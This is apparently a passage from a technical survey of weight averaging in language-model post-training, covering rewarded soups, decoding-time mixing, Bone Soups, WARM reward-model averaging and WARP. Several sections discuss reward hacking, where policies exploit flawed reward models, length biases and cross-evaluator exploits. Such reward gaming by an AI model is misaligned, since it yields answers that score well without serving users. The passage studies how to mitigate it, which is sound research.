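If Cohere's findings hold elsewhere, averaging before preference training may help more than averaging after it. A better θ0 could make preference training more productive without shortening it. None of these findings comes from comparing an average of short preference runs with one longer run, so they don't establish that the average can match the longer run.

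### Rewarded soups: one policy for each reward

All the ingredients of a model soup pursue the same goal. Developers often have several goals that conflict, such as summaries that cover everything and summaries that contain no errors. The usual solution is to choose a weight μ between 0 and 1 and train a policy on the mixed reward

(1 − μ)R1 + μR2

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, called mixed-reward training here, each compromise needs its own μ and its own training run. The developer must therefore choose the compromises before training, when the users' preferences may still be unknown.

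Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, mix the weights instead of the rewards. Their method has three steps:

1. Starting from the same θ0, train one specialist policy for each reward. This gives θ1, θ2 and so on.
2. Form averages Σ λiθi with various coefficients λi, all at least zero and summing to one.
3. Score these averages on validation prompts with the user's preferred mix of rewards, and deploy the best one. If the user's weights are known, simply setting λ = μ is a quicker alternative.

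Developers can therefore choose the compromise between rewards after training. Changing it means averaging the weights again and running some inference, and the deployed policy is still a single model of the original size.

The method depends on two hypotheses. One extends linear mode connectivity to several rewards. For every reward Rk,

Rk(Σ λiθi) ≥ Σ λiRk(θi)

For example, if one specialist scores 1 on R1 and 0 on R2, and the other does the reverse, their midpoint should score at least 0.5 on each. On a plot with one reward on each axis, the soups then lie on or above the straight line between the specialists.

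The other, stronger hypothesis is that the soups make up the Pareto front of all the policies that the same procedure could train. If this is true, for every fixed weighting of the rewards, some λ gives an optimal soup. Rame and colleagues describe both as working hypotheses and test them mainly by experiment.

### The language experiments

Rame and colleagues started with a version of Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-7b that had undergone supervised fine-tuning on the Alpaca instruction data. They trained the specialists with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, and updated only LoRA weights. The outputs were only 16 to 32 tokens long. The language experiments took about 4,000 GPU-hours in total.

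The most useful comparisons are on summaries of Reuters news articles and Reddit posts. One reward model scored completeness and the other scored faithfulness to the source. For both tasks, Rame and colleagues trained a specialist on each reward and also ran mixed-reward training at several values of μ, so they could compare the whole front from interpolating the specialists' weights with the whole front from mixed-reward training.

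They measured each front by its hypervolume, which in this paper means the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better. Mixed-reward training did somewhat better on news (0.340 against 0.367 for rewarded soups), and rewarded soups did marginally better on Reddit (1.176 against 1.186). Differences this small between a handful of reinforcement-learning runs don't establish which method is better, but they do show that two runs came close to the results of many.

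Rame and colleagues also tested soups on Stack Exchange questions, film reviews and a helpful assistant. On these tasks, the soups' scores passed through or near those of a model trained on an equal mix of the two rewards. These tests are easier than the summaries because most of the reward models judged the same thing, whether an answer was adequate, and differed only in architecture and training. On the assistant task, they also averaged four specialists with equal weights, which balanced all four rewards reasonably well.

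Every score came from the reward models used in training, so part of the gain could be reward hacking. But the soups' text showed no sign of breaking down. Its perplexity, which measures how surprising the text is to another language model, fell between the specialists'.

Rame and colleagues also doubled the length of training on the news task, because longer runs might move the specialists' weights too far apart to average. The soups still formed a good front. However, LoRA updates and a KL penalty both limit how far a policy can move, so full fine-tuning at a high learning rate could behave differently.

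### Eleven compromises from two runs

Mixed-reward training needs eleven runs to cover eleven compromises between two rewards, with μ at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. A rewarded soup needs only the two runs at the extremes, because averaging their weights produces the other nine models. If each run took 12 GPU-hours, as the full Zephyr run did, the total would fall from 132 GPU-hours to 24.

The saving grows quickly with the number of rewards, because the possible mixes multiply while the specialists increase one at a time.

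| Rewards | Mixes in steps of 0.1 | Runs for mixed-reward training | Runs for a rewarded soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 11 | 2 |
| 3 | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| 4 | 286 | 286 | 4 |

Training 286 policies is impractical, so mixed-reward training would in practice use a coarser grid, which would fit most users less well. Rame and colleagues compared it with rewarded soups by the reward that a user with random preferences could expect from the best available policy. By this measure, mixed-reward training needed many more than two runs to match a two-run soup.

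Rewarded soups save whole training runs and later retraining, but they don't shorten any run, because each specialist trains for the full length. With two rewards, a soup takes two runs, so it saves runs only if the developer wants at least three mixes of the rewards. A developer who knows in advance that one particular mix is enough can train on it in a single run.

Averaging also reduces training when a developer adds a reward. The developer trains one new specialist to average with the existing ones, and doesn't have to retrain every earlier mix. They must still evaluate the new averages, and the number of candidates grows with each specialist.

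### Opposed rewards and distant policies

Rame and colleagues analysed when the method should fail by assuming that each reward falls quadratically with distance from its own best weights. If the two rewards are equally sensitive to each weight, the best policy for any compromise lies on the line between the specialists. In general, though, the rewards depend strongly on different weights, so the ideal policy would use a different λ for each weight, but a soup applies one λ to them all.

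Let κ be the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures in any direction, and let Δ be the reward each specialist gives up on its own goal when the other replaces it, assuming that this loss is the same for both. The best soup then falls short of the true optimum by at most

Δ · μ²(1 − μ)²(κ − 1)² / [μ(1 − μ)(κ − 1)² + κ]

For an equal mix of the rewards (μ = 0.5), this bound works out as follows:

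| Curvature ratio κ | Largest possible shortfall |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.8% of Δ |
| 10 | 16.7% of Δ |
| very large | 25% of Δ |

Opposed rewards make this worse. Their curvatures tend to differ more, which raises κ, and they pull the specialists further apart, which makes the quadratic approximation and linear connectivity less reliable.

The experiments follow this pattern. In image captioning, rewarded soups did best against mixed-reward training when the two rewards were similar measures of word overlap. Mixed-reward training did better when one of the rewards was METEOR, which also credits synonyms and conflicted with the other metrics. In image generation, soups beat mixed-reward training with two similar measures of beauty, but the results worsened after Rame and colleagues added a reward for detecting unsafe content, which conflicted with image quality. They acknowledge that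 fully antagonistic rewards are likely to give less favourable results.

As a partial remedy, they also trained one policy on the equal mix in the captioning experiment and interpolated between it and each specialist. This improved the front, presumably because the policies in each pair were closer together. A developer with opposed rewards could therefore train a third policy on the equal mix and still avoid eight of the eleven runs.

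How far the policies have moved seems to matter more for merging than how many training steps they took. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) compares models trained for mathematics, instruction following and code, using either SFT or reinforcement learning. It merges them with TIES, a variant of task arithmetic that drops small weight changes and resolves conflicting signs before combining the rest. After merging, the SFT models lost 28.7% on instruction following, while models trained with three reinforcement-learning algorithms lost between 0.3% and 2.6%.

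The result held across other base models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, where SFT models lost 17.7% to 35.6% and reinforcement-learning models ranged from a loss of 4.6% to a gain of 0.4%. The pattern was the same with task arithmetic, a simpler method. A plausible reason is that SFT can move the weights much further than preference training does, as it did in the Zephyr run. But these models learned different skills from different data, so combining them is harder than averaging two policies that answer the same prompts.

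### Mixing outputs instead of weights

The KL algebra that showed how to change the penalty for one policy also works for several. Suppose that each specialist πi is the best policy for its own reward Ri under the same penalty β, so that πi is proportional to πref · exp(Ri/β). Raise each specialist's probabilities to the power wi, where the weights wi sum to one, and multiply them. The result is proportional to

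πref · exp(Σ wiRi/β)

This is exactly the best policy for the mixed reward. Training on the mixed reward and mixing the specialists' outputs therefore target the same policy for any rewards, even strongly conflicting ones.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, turn this into multi-objective decoding (MOD), which averages the specialists' logits one token at a time. They also prove that weight averaging has no comparable guarantee. For some networks and sets of rewards with a KL penalty, no average of the specialists' weights is optimal.

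The proof shows that such failures can exist, not that they are common. Shi and colleagues construct a simple one. In an attention layer, reversing the signs of both the query and key matrices leaves the output unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. Averaging the original with the reversed version sets both matrices to zero. Two specialists from one SFT checkpoint are very unlikely to differ in this way, since a short run would have to flip the sign of every entry. At the other extreme, if training changes only a final linear layer, averaging the weights gives the same model as averaging the logits.

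Shi and colleagues used PPO to train LLaMA-2 7B specialists for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. MOD had a clearly better front than rewarded soups for every pair of these rewards, and its overall reward was 12.8% higher when all three were weighted equally. However, training on the mixed reward was better than MOD for harmlessness against humour. The guarantee assumes that every specialist is optimal and that the mixture applies to whole answers. Neither condition holds exactly for real specialists mixed token by token.

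To get its better rewards, MOD must run all the specialists for each token, although low-rank adapters reduce the memory it needs. Rame and colleagues had already seen the same trade-off in captioning, where averaging the predictions of two specialists beat averaging their weights. They argued that the comparison is unfair because the ensemble doubles the computation needed for inference. This argument is strong for a model with millions of users, but much weaker for a developer who needs to try a few compromises before settling on one, because the slow method only has to run during the search.

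Shi and colleagues also tried coefficients outside the range from 0 to 1, to push a policy away from one of its rewards. With coefficients of 5 and −4, MOD, which mixes logits, still produced coherent (and harmful) text, while the weight average repeated a single word. The rewarded-soup recipe keeps its coefficients between 0 and 1, although Rame and colleagues report that negative coefficients can remove some unwanted behaviours.

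### Choosing better ingredients

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, keep weight averaging and change what goes into it. Policies trained on a single reward, they argue, can be the wrong ingredients. Their example is a model with two weights, x and y, and two rewards:

r1 = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r2 = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The specialists end at (1, 1) and (3, −1). A user who values both rewards equally would get their plain average, (2, 0). The best point for that user is (2, −0.6), because r2 is four times as sensitive to y as r1 is. The mean of the two rewards is −3.5 at (2, 0) and −2.6 at (2, −0.6).

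Much of this loss comes from setting λ equal to the user's weights. Giving the second specialist a coefficient of 0.71 instead of 0.5 raises the mean reward to about −2.86, according to a short calculation that is not in *Bone Soups*. That recovers about 70% of the loss without further training, which is the most that any point on the line can recover. The original recipe already allows a developer to choose λ on validation data.

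Xie and colleagues reach it by training each policy on a mix of rewards in which one dominates. In the example, one policy trains on 40% r1 and 60% r2, and the other on 60% r1 and 40% r2. Their average is about (2, −0.58), with a mean reward of −2.60. The method uses the same idea as putting a mixed-reward policy in the middle of the line, but it needs no third training run.

The price is that users with extreme preferences now fall outside the ingredients. Suppose that the two policies trained on 70/30 and 30/70 mixes and that a user cares only about the first reward. The method solves for coefficients that reproduce this preference:

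0.7λ1 + 0.3λ2 = 1 and 0.3λ1 + 0.7λ2 = 0

The solution is λ1 = 1.75 and λ2 = −0.75, so the soup has to extrapolate past the first policy. These weights are less alarming here than they would be for two specialists, because policies trained on overlapping rewards should lie closer together.

Xie and colleagues compared their method with rewarded soups and MOD on LLaMA-2 7B. They measured hypervolume from a poor reference point, so a higher value is better here.

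| Trade-off | Rewarded soups | MOD | Bone Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.24 |
| Helpful and humorous | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.24 |
| Faithful and preferred summaries | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.12 |

Rewarded soups and MOD performed almost equally well in this test, though Shi and colleagues had found a clear advantage for MOD with the same model family on the same assistant task. The size of that advantage probably depends on how the specialists were trained. On this evidence, using better specialists helped far more than combining their logits instead of their weights.

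Some of Bone Soup's lead may come from extrapolation. Xie and colleagues also extrapolate the merged model away from the SFT checkpoint, with α between 0.1 and 0.5 chosen on validation data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ingredients. The method also takes somewhat more training. To choose how strongly one reward should dominate, they try three values, each for 20% of the full number of steps. With two rewards, this adds at most 1.2 runs' worth of training to the two final runs, and the total is still well below eleven.

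The comparison with mixed-reward training is less clear. On question answering with the smaller T5-large, rewarded soups had a higher hypervolume than mixed-reward training on all three pairs of goals. But the mixed-reward fronts had only two or three points, while the soups' had ten or eleven, and a sparse front covers less area even if every point on it is excellent. With three goals at once, mixed-reward training beat the rewarded-soup front throughout, and Bone Soup beat both. All these scores come from reward models, except in one comparison where GPT-4 also rated Bone Soup above rewarded soups. Xie and colleagues did no human evaluation.

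### When training on everything at once does worse

A single training run cannot always learn from all the rewards together. The case against rewarded soups assumes that it can, because it treats mixed-reward training as the standard to reach. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a language model for corporate use whose developers first tried joint training with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. Joint training repeatedly damaged instruction following, with the model becoming less strict about the constraints in users' requests as it improved on the other rewards.

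The developers then trained three experts from one SFT checkpoint, for instruction following, function calling and general use. They merged them by spherical averaging, first combining the instruction-following and function-calling experts and then adding the general one. This is the structure of a rewarded soup, but they used it for a different reason. They wanted one good compromise, and trained the experts separately to stop the rewards from interfering with one another. This took three reinforcement-learning runs, where joint training would have taken one.

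Merging such experts usually loses part of what each has learned. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) reports a task-arithmetic merge of three agents trained with reinforcement learning for coding, tool use and long-term memory. On coding tests, the base model averaged 41.08, the coding agent 50.92 and the merged model 48.54, so the merged model had about three quarters of the coding agent's gain. Some of that may have come from the tool-use and memory agents, which also coded better than the base model, averaging 44.44 and 46.06.

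A little more training after the merge may recover some of the loss. The corporate model's developers tested a short pass of supervised fine-tuning, which they call polishing. In a pipeline like this, averaging replaces the joint reinforcement-learning run, but some training still follows the merge.

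## Averaging reward models so that policy training can run longer

Soups average policies after training, when a flawed reward model has already harmed them. *WARM* (weight averaged reward models; Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) instead averages the reward models before policy training begins. This is meant to delay reward hacking, so that a policy can train for more steps before its answers get worse.

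Ramé and colleagues give two reasons why a reward model misjudges answers. The first is distribution shift. The reward model learns from a fixed set of comparisons, but the policy's answers change during training, so the reward model soon has to score answers unlike those it learned from. The second is wrong or inconsistent labels. People who compare answers get tired, misunderstand the task, or fall back on simple cues such as length and politeness. The labellers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

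### Building the averaged reward model

A reward model is usually the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single score. WARM produces one as follows:

1. Add the same final layer to the starting weights of every run. To prepare this layer, train it alone while the rest of the network stays frozen, which is called linear probing.
2. Fine-tune M reward models on the same preference data, with small differences between the runs.
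3. Average the M sets of weights equally, and use the resulting model as the reward in policy training.

Linear probing matters because a random final layer would distort the network's existing features early in fine-tuning. The runs would then drift further apart, and averaging them might fail. As with model soups, the averaged models should be close together but not identical.

Ramé and colleagues varied the order of the data, the learning rate (1e-5, 4e-5 or 1e-4) and the dropout rate, the share of units randomly switched off during training. They also varied the starting point, using checkpoints saved after 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 steps of one SFT run, a method they call Baklava after the diamond shape of its diagram. The checkpoints all share the same pre-training, and using them adds no training because the SFT run produces them anyway.

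Averaging several checkpoints from a single reward-model run takes less compute than training separate models, but it worked less well because the early checkpoints were less accurate and the late ones were too similar. WARM therefore uses separate runs.

For the main experiments, Ramé and colleagues trained ten reward models and ranked them by accuracy on a test set of unfamiliar summaries. WARM with M = 6 averages the best six. Because they also reported accuracy on this test set, those figures are probably slightly too high.

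### Averaging weights and averaging predictions

The usual alternative is a prediction ensemble, which averages the M reward models' scores instead of their weights. Both methods cancel some of the error that differs between runs. This should help most on unfamiliar answers, where the runs disagree more, which is why WARM is expected to be robust to distribution shift.

The direct gain in accuracy was small. Ramé and colleagues combined pairs of reward models in varying proportions and tested them on the unfamiliar summaries. The single models, ensembles and weight averages all scored between about 75.8% and 76.5%, and the ensembles and weight averages had nearly identical scores.

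The argument about wrong labels depends on a difference between the two methods. Ramé and colleagues use a toy network in which one layer detects features of an answer and the next turns them into a score. Each run learns feature j in both layers with probability p, and otherwise in neither.

An ensemble multiplies the two layers within each run and then averages the results, so the feature ends up with strength p. Weight averaging first averages each layer, which gives strength p in both, and then multiplies them, which gives p². With L layers, the strength would be p to the power L. The same calculation for six runs gives:

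| Runs that learned the feature | Strength after averaging predictions | Strength after averaging weights |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 of 6 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 3 of 6 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 of 6 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

A training run has to memorise some peculiarity of an example to fit its wrong label, and different runs tend to memorise different peculiarities. Most runs learn the features that predict preferences. Weight averaging should therefore keep the shared features and suppress much of what each run has memorised, while an ensemble keeps more of both.

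The toy network probably exaggerates this effect. Each of its features is either fully learned or absent, but a pre-trained model already has most of its features, and fine-tuning adjusts them. When the adjustments are small, the two methods agree to first order and differ only in the product of the changes to the two layers, which is much smaller.

### Accuracy with a quarter of the labels wrong

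The experiments used Reddit posts and their summaries from a dataset of 123,000 posts. PaLM-L, a large Google language model, labeled which summary in each pair was better. The reward models were versions of the much smaller PaLM-XXS. The unfamiliar test set contained 92,000 comparisons between summaries from various other policies.

Ramé and colleagues then swapped 25% of the training labels and compared weight averages of two reward models with ensembles of the same two.

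| Examples | Weight average compared with ensemble |
|---|---|
| Training examples with swapped labels | agrees less often with the wrong label |
| Training examples with correct labels | slightly less accurate |
| Validation examples | equal or slightly more accurate |
| Unfamiliar summaries | more accurate |

The largest differences, up to about six percentage points, were on the swapped labels. On unfamiliar summaries, the advantage was at most about two points.

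The pattern fits the argument, but averaging left most of the memorisation in place. The averaged models still agreed with roughly a third to just over half of the wrong labels, depending on the pair. A model that had learned nothing from those labels would agree with about 23% of them, judging by its accuracy of about 77% on validation data. Accuracy on unfamiliar summaries also fell, from about 76% without the swapped labels to between 69% and 73% with them.

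### Better selection and a later collapse

Accuracy on fixed comparisons doesn't show how well a reward model stays reliable when a policy optimises against it. Ramé and colleagues tested this with PaLM-L, which compared summaries in pairs, and with a control reward model that was larger than the averaged ones, had been pre-trained separately, and scored 80.1% on the unfamiliar comparisons.

In best-of-N sampling, the SFT model writes N summaries and the reward model picks one. Ramé and colleagues used N up to 8 with a PaLM generator and up to 1,000 with a T5 generator. The summaries WARM picked had a higher control reward than those picked by the two best single models or by a two-model ensemble, and averaging six models worked better than averaging two. PaLM-L preferred WARM's picks to randomly chosen summaries up to 92.5% of the time.

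Best-of-N is a mild test because the policy never trains against the reward model. With the T5 generator, performance kept improving as N increased, so the test did not reach the point where optimisation starts to do harm.

Ramé and colleagues trained PaLM-XS policies by reinforcement learning, using a KL penalty and a version of REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO. As training continued, the control reward rose, peaked and then collapsed, as the gold score had for Gao and colleagues. With WARM, the control reward reached a higher peak and stayed high for longer.

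The best policy was trained for 3,500 steps with a reward model averaged from six. With PaLM-L as the judge, its summaries beat the SFT model's 99.8% of the time. They won 79.4% of the time against those of a policy trained for 3,000 steps with the best single reward model.

Ramé and colleagues plot the delay before the collapse but don't give a number for it. The 3,500 and 3,000 steps are only a rough guide to its length. If the single-model policy was also close to its best at 3,000 steps, the useful part of the run grew by about 500 steps, or a sixth. Both counts seem to include a 2,000-step warm-up, so the proportional gain in useful training could be larger.

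Delaying the collapse does not guarantee a better final policy. Averaging ten reward models delayed it but did not raise the peak. Ramé and colleagues suspect this was because the last four models were less accurate than the first six.

The two-model ensemble led to early reward hacking and a much lower control reward than a WARM average of two models. This is surprising because the two methods had nearly the same accuracy on fixed comparisons. Ramé and colleagues argue that weight averaging also makes the reward smoother, so that a small change to an answer changes its score less, and that this stabilises reinforcement learning. They didn't test larger ensembles in these runs because those took too much compute.

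### More useful steps, at the cost of more reward models

With WARM, each policy still trains by reinforcement learning from θ0, often for longer than before, but more of its steps improve the answers. In the formula of Gao and colleagues, this corresponds to a smaller b, which moves the peak farther from the SFT model.

With an averaged reward model, a developer can stop training later or weaken the KL penalty. Ramé and colleagues found that the best penalty was weaker with WARM than with a single reward model. WARM also gave a higher control reward at the same KL, so it may improve the policy even without a longer run.

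A policy whose training stopped long before its peak would mostly benefit from more steps, whatever the reward model. In DPO, the reward model is implicit in the policy, so averaging the reward models of several runs means averaging the policies, as in a model soup.

The extra computation comes before policy training. Ordinary RLHF needs one reward-model run, while the main WARM experiments used ten, six of which went into the best average. Each run took 10,000 steps with a batch size of 128. The runs can proceed in parallel without exchanging data, and a developer who already searches over hyperparameters may have trained several suitable models anyway.

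With averaged weights, policy training takes the same compute as with one reward model. A six-model ensemble must hold and run all six models, which would add about 2.2 million scores over 3,500 policy steps with a batch size of 128. Training a single reward model involves processing about 2.6 million summaries, assuming 128 pairs per batch, and also updating the weights. For one policy run, averaging therefore saves less compute than it takes to train one of the reward models. The saving matters more when many policy runs use the same reward model, or when memory is limited.

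A larger reward model might be a better use of the same compute. None of the averages of small models scored much above 76.5% on unfamiliar summaries, compared with 80.1% for the larger control model. Ramé and colleagues did not compare the two options using equal compute. They also did not test WARM against collecting new comparisons as the policy changes, which can also make the reward model more reliable but requires continual labelling.

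### WARM as a baseline in later tests

Two papers from 2025 include WARM as a baseline. Both promote rival methods and share a first author, so they are not fully independent. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with PPO. GPT-4 then judged answers from policies trained with their own reward model, InfoRM, against answers from policies trained with each alternative.

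The table shows how often InfoRM won, so a lower figure means a stronger opponent. Each figure is an average over the four models and two test sets per column, calculated from the published results.

| Opponent | InfoRM's wins, helpfulness tests | InfoRM's wins, harmlessness tests |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 60.3% | 69.3% |
| WARM | 54.3% | 59.9% |
| Ensemble, mean score | 39.6% | 53.0% |
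| Ensemble, lowest score | 43.9% | 53.6% |
| Ensemble, penalty for disagreement | 44.2% | 55.0% |
| One reward model with a KL penalty | 58.5% | 32.8% |

By this indirect measure, WARM did better than a single reward model in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and test set, but worse than all three ensembles in all 16. Ramé and colleagues had found that WARM did better than ensembles, though their ensembles had only two members. One possible reason for WARM's worse results here is that an ensemble can lower the reward when its members disagree, which a single averaged model cannot do. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the ensemble that only averaged its members' scores also did better than WARM.

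Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a different ranking in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*. On Llama3-8B, WARM did better than plain PPO and the mean-score ensemble on all four test sets, with mixed results against the other two ensembles. The mean-score ensemble did better than WARM in the InfoRM paper, which used the same base model and three of the same test sets. Together, the papers support WARM over a single reward model in most cases, but they don't settle whether averaging weights is better than averaging predictions.

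The KL penalty is a serious competitor to WARM because it requires no additional reward models. In the InfoRM tests, a single reward model with a KL penalty was a much stronger opponent than WARM on harmlessness but a somewhat weaker one on helpfulness. The WARM policies in those tests apparently trained without the penalty, whereas Ramé and colleagues combined it with WARM. The tests also compare only finished policies, so they don't measure how long WARM delays collapse.

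### Biases that every reward model shares

In the toy network, a feature that all six runs learn keeps its full strength after averaging. Averaging therefore preserves a harmful feature, such as length, as fully as a useful one, such as accuracy. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every reward model relies mainly on the length of a summary, WARM is likely to do so too.

Prediction ensembles have the same problem, though their members can be more varied. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles generalised better when their members had different pre-training seeds than when only the fine-tuning seeds differed. Even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because all their members made similar errors. WARM cannot easily combine models with different pre-training seeds, because averaging weights depends on shared pre-training.

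Models from different developers can also share weaknesses. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward in one experiment was the average judgement of four language models from different families. The reward became smoother during training, but the policy still found exploits that worked across the evaluators. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) report in *Alignment Tampering* that existing methods, including WARM, did not fully remove a bias that came from the preference data without making the answers worse.

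Reward models trained on comparisons from different groups of labellers might share fewer biases, and Ramé and colleagues propose averaging them. They tested only a related case, averaging one reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons with another trained on harmlessness comparisons. The averaged model could score both qualities, but they did not train a policy with it.

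## WARP: averaging during and between reinforcement-learning runs

WARP (weight averaged rewarded policies) averages the policy's weights at three points in reinforcement learning and leaves the reward model unchanged, whereas WARM changes only the reward model. Ramé and colleagues designed WARP to increase reward without losing the KL penalty's protection.

Each iteration of WARP starts from weights θinit, which in the first iteration are the SFT checkpoint θ0:

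1. Run reinforcement learning M times from θinit, for T steps each. In each run, the KL penalty compares the policy with a moving average of that policy's own weights instead of with the SFT model.
2. Merge the M trained policies by spherical interpolation, which combines their task vectors along an arc.
3. Interpolate from the merged policy back towards θinit, keeping only a fraction η of the distance.
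4. Use the result as θinit for the next iteration.

After the last iteration, the developer can interpolate between θ0 and the final merged policy to choose a balance of reward and KL.

The experiments used Gemma 7B, an open model that Google released in 2024. Each run used REINFORCE with 128 answers per step, a learning rate of 1e-6 and a penalty strength β of 0.1. By default, M was 2, T was 9,000 steps and η was 0.3.

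### A reference model that follows the policy

In ordinary RLHF, the reference model in the KL penalty stays fixed for the whole run. WARP replaces it with an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's weights θ, updated after every step:

θema ← (1 − μ)θema + μθ

With μ = 0.01, the starting weights make up 37% of the average after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. For most of a 9,000-step run, the penalty therefore compares the policy with an average of its own weights over roughly the last few hundred steps.

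A simplified calculation shows how this differs from a fixed reference. It builds on equations in *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026), which analyses moving references in reinforcement learning. Suppose the reward pushes one weight by sg at every step, where s is the learning rate and g is the reward gradient. Let f measure how sensitive the policy's outputs are to that weight. Close to the reference, the KL penalty pulls the weight back with a force of about βf times its distance from the reference.

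With a fixed reference, the weight stops moving once the two forces balance, at a distance of g/(βf). With a moving reference, the gap between the policy and its average settles at a constant size, and the weight keeps moving by

sg · μ/(μ + sβf)

at every step. The penalty now limits the policy's speed instead of its total distance, and it slows the most sensitive weights most. Neither paper gives this formula for the speed, and it assumes plain gradient steps with constant g and f, whereas WARP used the Adam optimiser. It does imply that halving μ and doubling β should slow training equally. When Ramé and colleagues tried μ = 0.005 and β = 0.2, the two changes did behave alike. Training slowed and the reward-KL front improved marginally.

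The penalty can also be too strong for the learning rate. Zhang and Ba show that, in the same model, the gap starts to oscillate once sβf exceeds 1 − μ in some direction, and grows without limit once sβf exceeds 2 − μ.

For Gemma, Ramé and colleagues compared one moving-reference setting with several penalty strengths under a fixed SFT reference:

| Reference | β | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.1 | reward levels off at about −0.62 |
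| SFT model | 0.01 | reward levels off at about −0.46 |
| no penalty | 0 | reward rises fast, and KL reaches 200 within about 1,000 steps |
| moving average | 0.1 | best front overall, matched by β = 0.01 only at low KL |

The moving average acts like a penalty that starts strong and weakens during the run. It may also act as a teacher, because averaged weights often perform better than the latest ones. In the fixed-reference runs, a moving average of the policies' weights gave a front as good as or better than that of the policies themselves.

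This part of WARP adds no reinforcement-learning steps. The developer only has to update the reference weights, which ordinary RLHF already holds in memory. But the penalty no longer keeps the policy near θ0, so the developer has to either decide when to stop training or pull the policy back afterwards.

Zhang and Ba later tried a moving reference on reasoning tasks, combining it with GRPO and a more accurate KL estimator. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 53.9% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, against 50.8% with ordinary GRPO. A 3-billion-parameter model with a search engine rose from 29.7% to 45.8% on HotpotQA, which asks questions that need several facts. These results reflect both the moving reference and the more accurate estimator, so the moving reference may account for only part of the gain.

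Zhang and Ba also changed how the penalty applies. WARP subtracts the log-ratio of the whole answer from its reward, which penalises each token for the divergence of later tokens as well as its own. They found that this did not help when answers contained long reasoning, and instead penalised each token only for its own divergence. Using WARP on a reasoning model would probably require the same change.

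### Merging along an arc

The M runs of an iteration share θinit, the reward model and all their hyperparameters. They differ only in the order of the prompts. For two of them, with task vectors δ1 and δ2 measured from θinit, spherical interpolation gives

θ = θinit + [sin((1 − λ)Ω)/sin Ω] · δ1 + [sin(λΩ)/sin Ω] · δ2

where Ω is the angle between the task vectors and λ is 0.5 for an equal merge. WARP applies the formula separately to each of Gemma's 28 layers, using that layer's own angle.

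Two task vectors of length 1 at a right angle, (1, 0) and (0, 1), have a plain average of (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of 0.71. Their spherical midpoint is (0.71, 0.71), which has a length of 1. Both points lie in the same direction from θinit, but the spherical midpoint is √2 times as far away. Spherical interpolation at 90 degrees is therefore equivalent to averaging the policies and then extrapolating by about 41%.

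The amount of extrapolation depends on the angle. If the task vectors have equal length, the spherical midpoint lies 1/cos(Ω/2) times as far from θinit as the plain average:

| Angle between task vectors | Length of the plain average | Extrapolation added by the arc |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0% |
| 40° | 0.94 | 6% |
| 60° | 0.87 | 15% |
| 80° | 0.77 | 31% |
| 90° | 0.71 | 41% |

Ramé and colleagues measured angles close to 90 degrees in every layer. They cite earlier work on supervised fine-tuning in which the angles were typically between 40 and 80 degrees. They suspect the difference arises because policies in reinforcement learning train on their own answers, while supervised runs all imitate the same answers. Interpolating along the arc would therefore help less when merging supervised models.

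The two policies moved so little from θinit that their full weights are almost parallel. With such a small angle between them, spherical interpolation of the full weights instead of the task vectors performed almost the same as a plain average.

In the earlier toy model of shortfall and noise, a plain average of two runs keeps the shared part of their task vectors and halves the variance of their independent errors. The spherical midpoint gives each run a coefficient of 0.71, so it multiplies the shared part by 1.41 and leaves the error variance the same as in a single run. In this model, the arc therefore takes a longer step than the plain average but loses the noise reduction. However, an angle near 90 degrees also means that the shared part is small compared with the rest of each task vector, and some of what differs between runs may be useful learning rather than error.

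The results are consistent with this. Merging along the arc gave a higher reward than either policy, at a slightly higher KL. A plain average reduced KL substantially but had less effect on reward. That may be why Cohere saw no gain from uniformly averaging preference runs when building Command A, although the training was different.

Ordinary averaging followed by extrapolation should reach many of the same points as spherical interpolation. If the angle between task vectors were the same in every layer and all the task vectors had the same length, the two methods would trace the same line for M = 2. Ramé and colleagues tested this by varying η from 0 to 2 for both. The fronts were similar at low KL, but the spherical one was better at high KL. Differences between layers could explain the gap, because spherical interpolation stretches each layer according to its own angle, while extrapolation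 applies a single strength to all of them.

For more than two policies, WARP merges the first two, then merges the result with the third at λ = 1/3, with the fourth at λ = 1/4, and so on. This gives the earlier runs more weight. With five perpendicular task vectors of equal length, the coefficients are 0.54, 0.54, 0.44, 0.36 and 0.31, so the first two runs each get about 1.7 times the weight of the last. These coefficients sum to about 2.2, while those of a plain average sum to 1. The WARP paper calls the procedure suboptimal but reports that results varied little across repetitions.

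The front of reward against KL kept improving as the number of merged policies, M, rose from 1 to 5. Adding policies mainly raised reward with spherical merging and mainly lowered KL with plain averaging. The lower KL is expected, since the average of M perpendicular vectors of equal length is only 1/√M as long as each of them.

Independent runs seem to be necessary. Averaging the checkpoints saved at 6,000, 7,000, 8,000 and 9,000 steps of one run did not improve the front after interpolating towards the starting weights. Checkpoints from the same run are probably too similar, a problem that also limited the benefit of averaging reward-model checkpoints in WARM.

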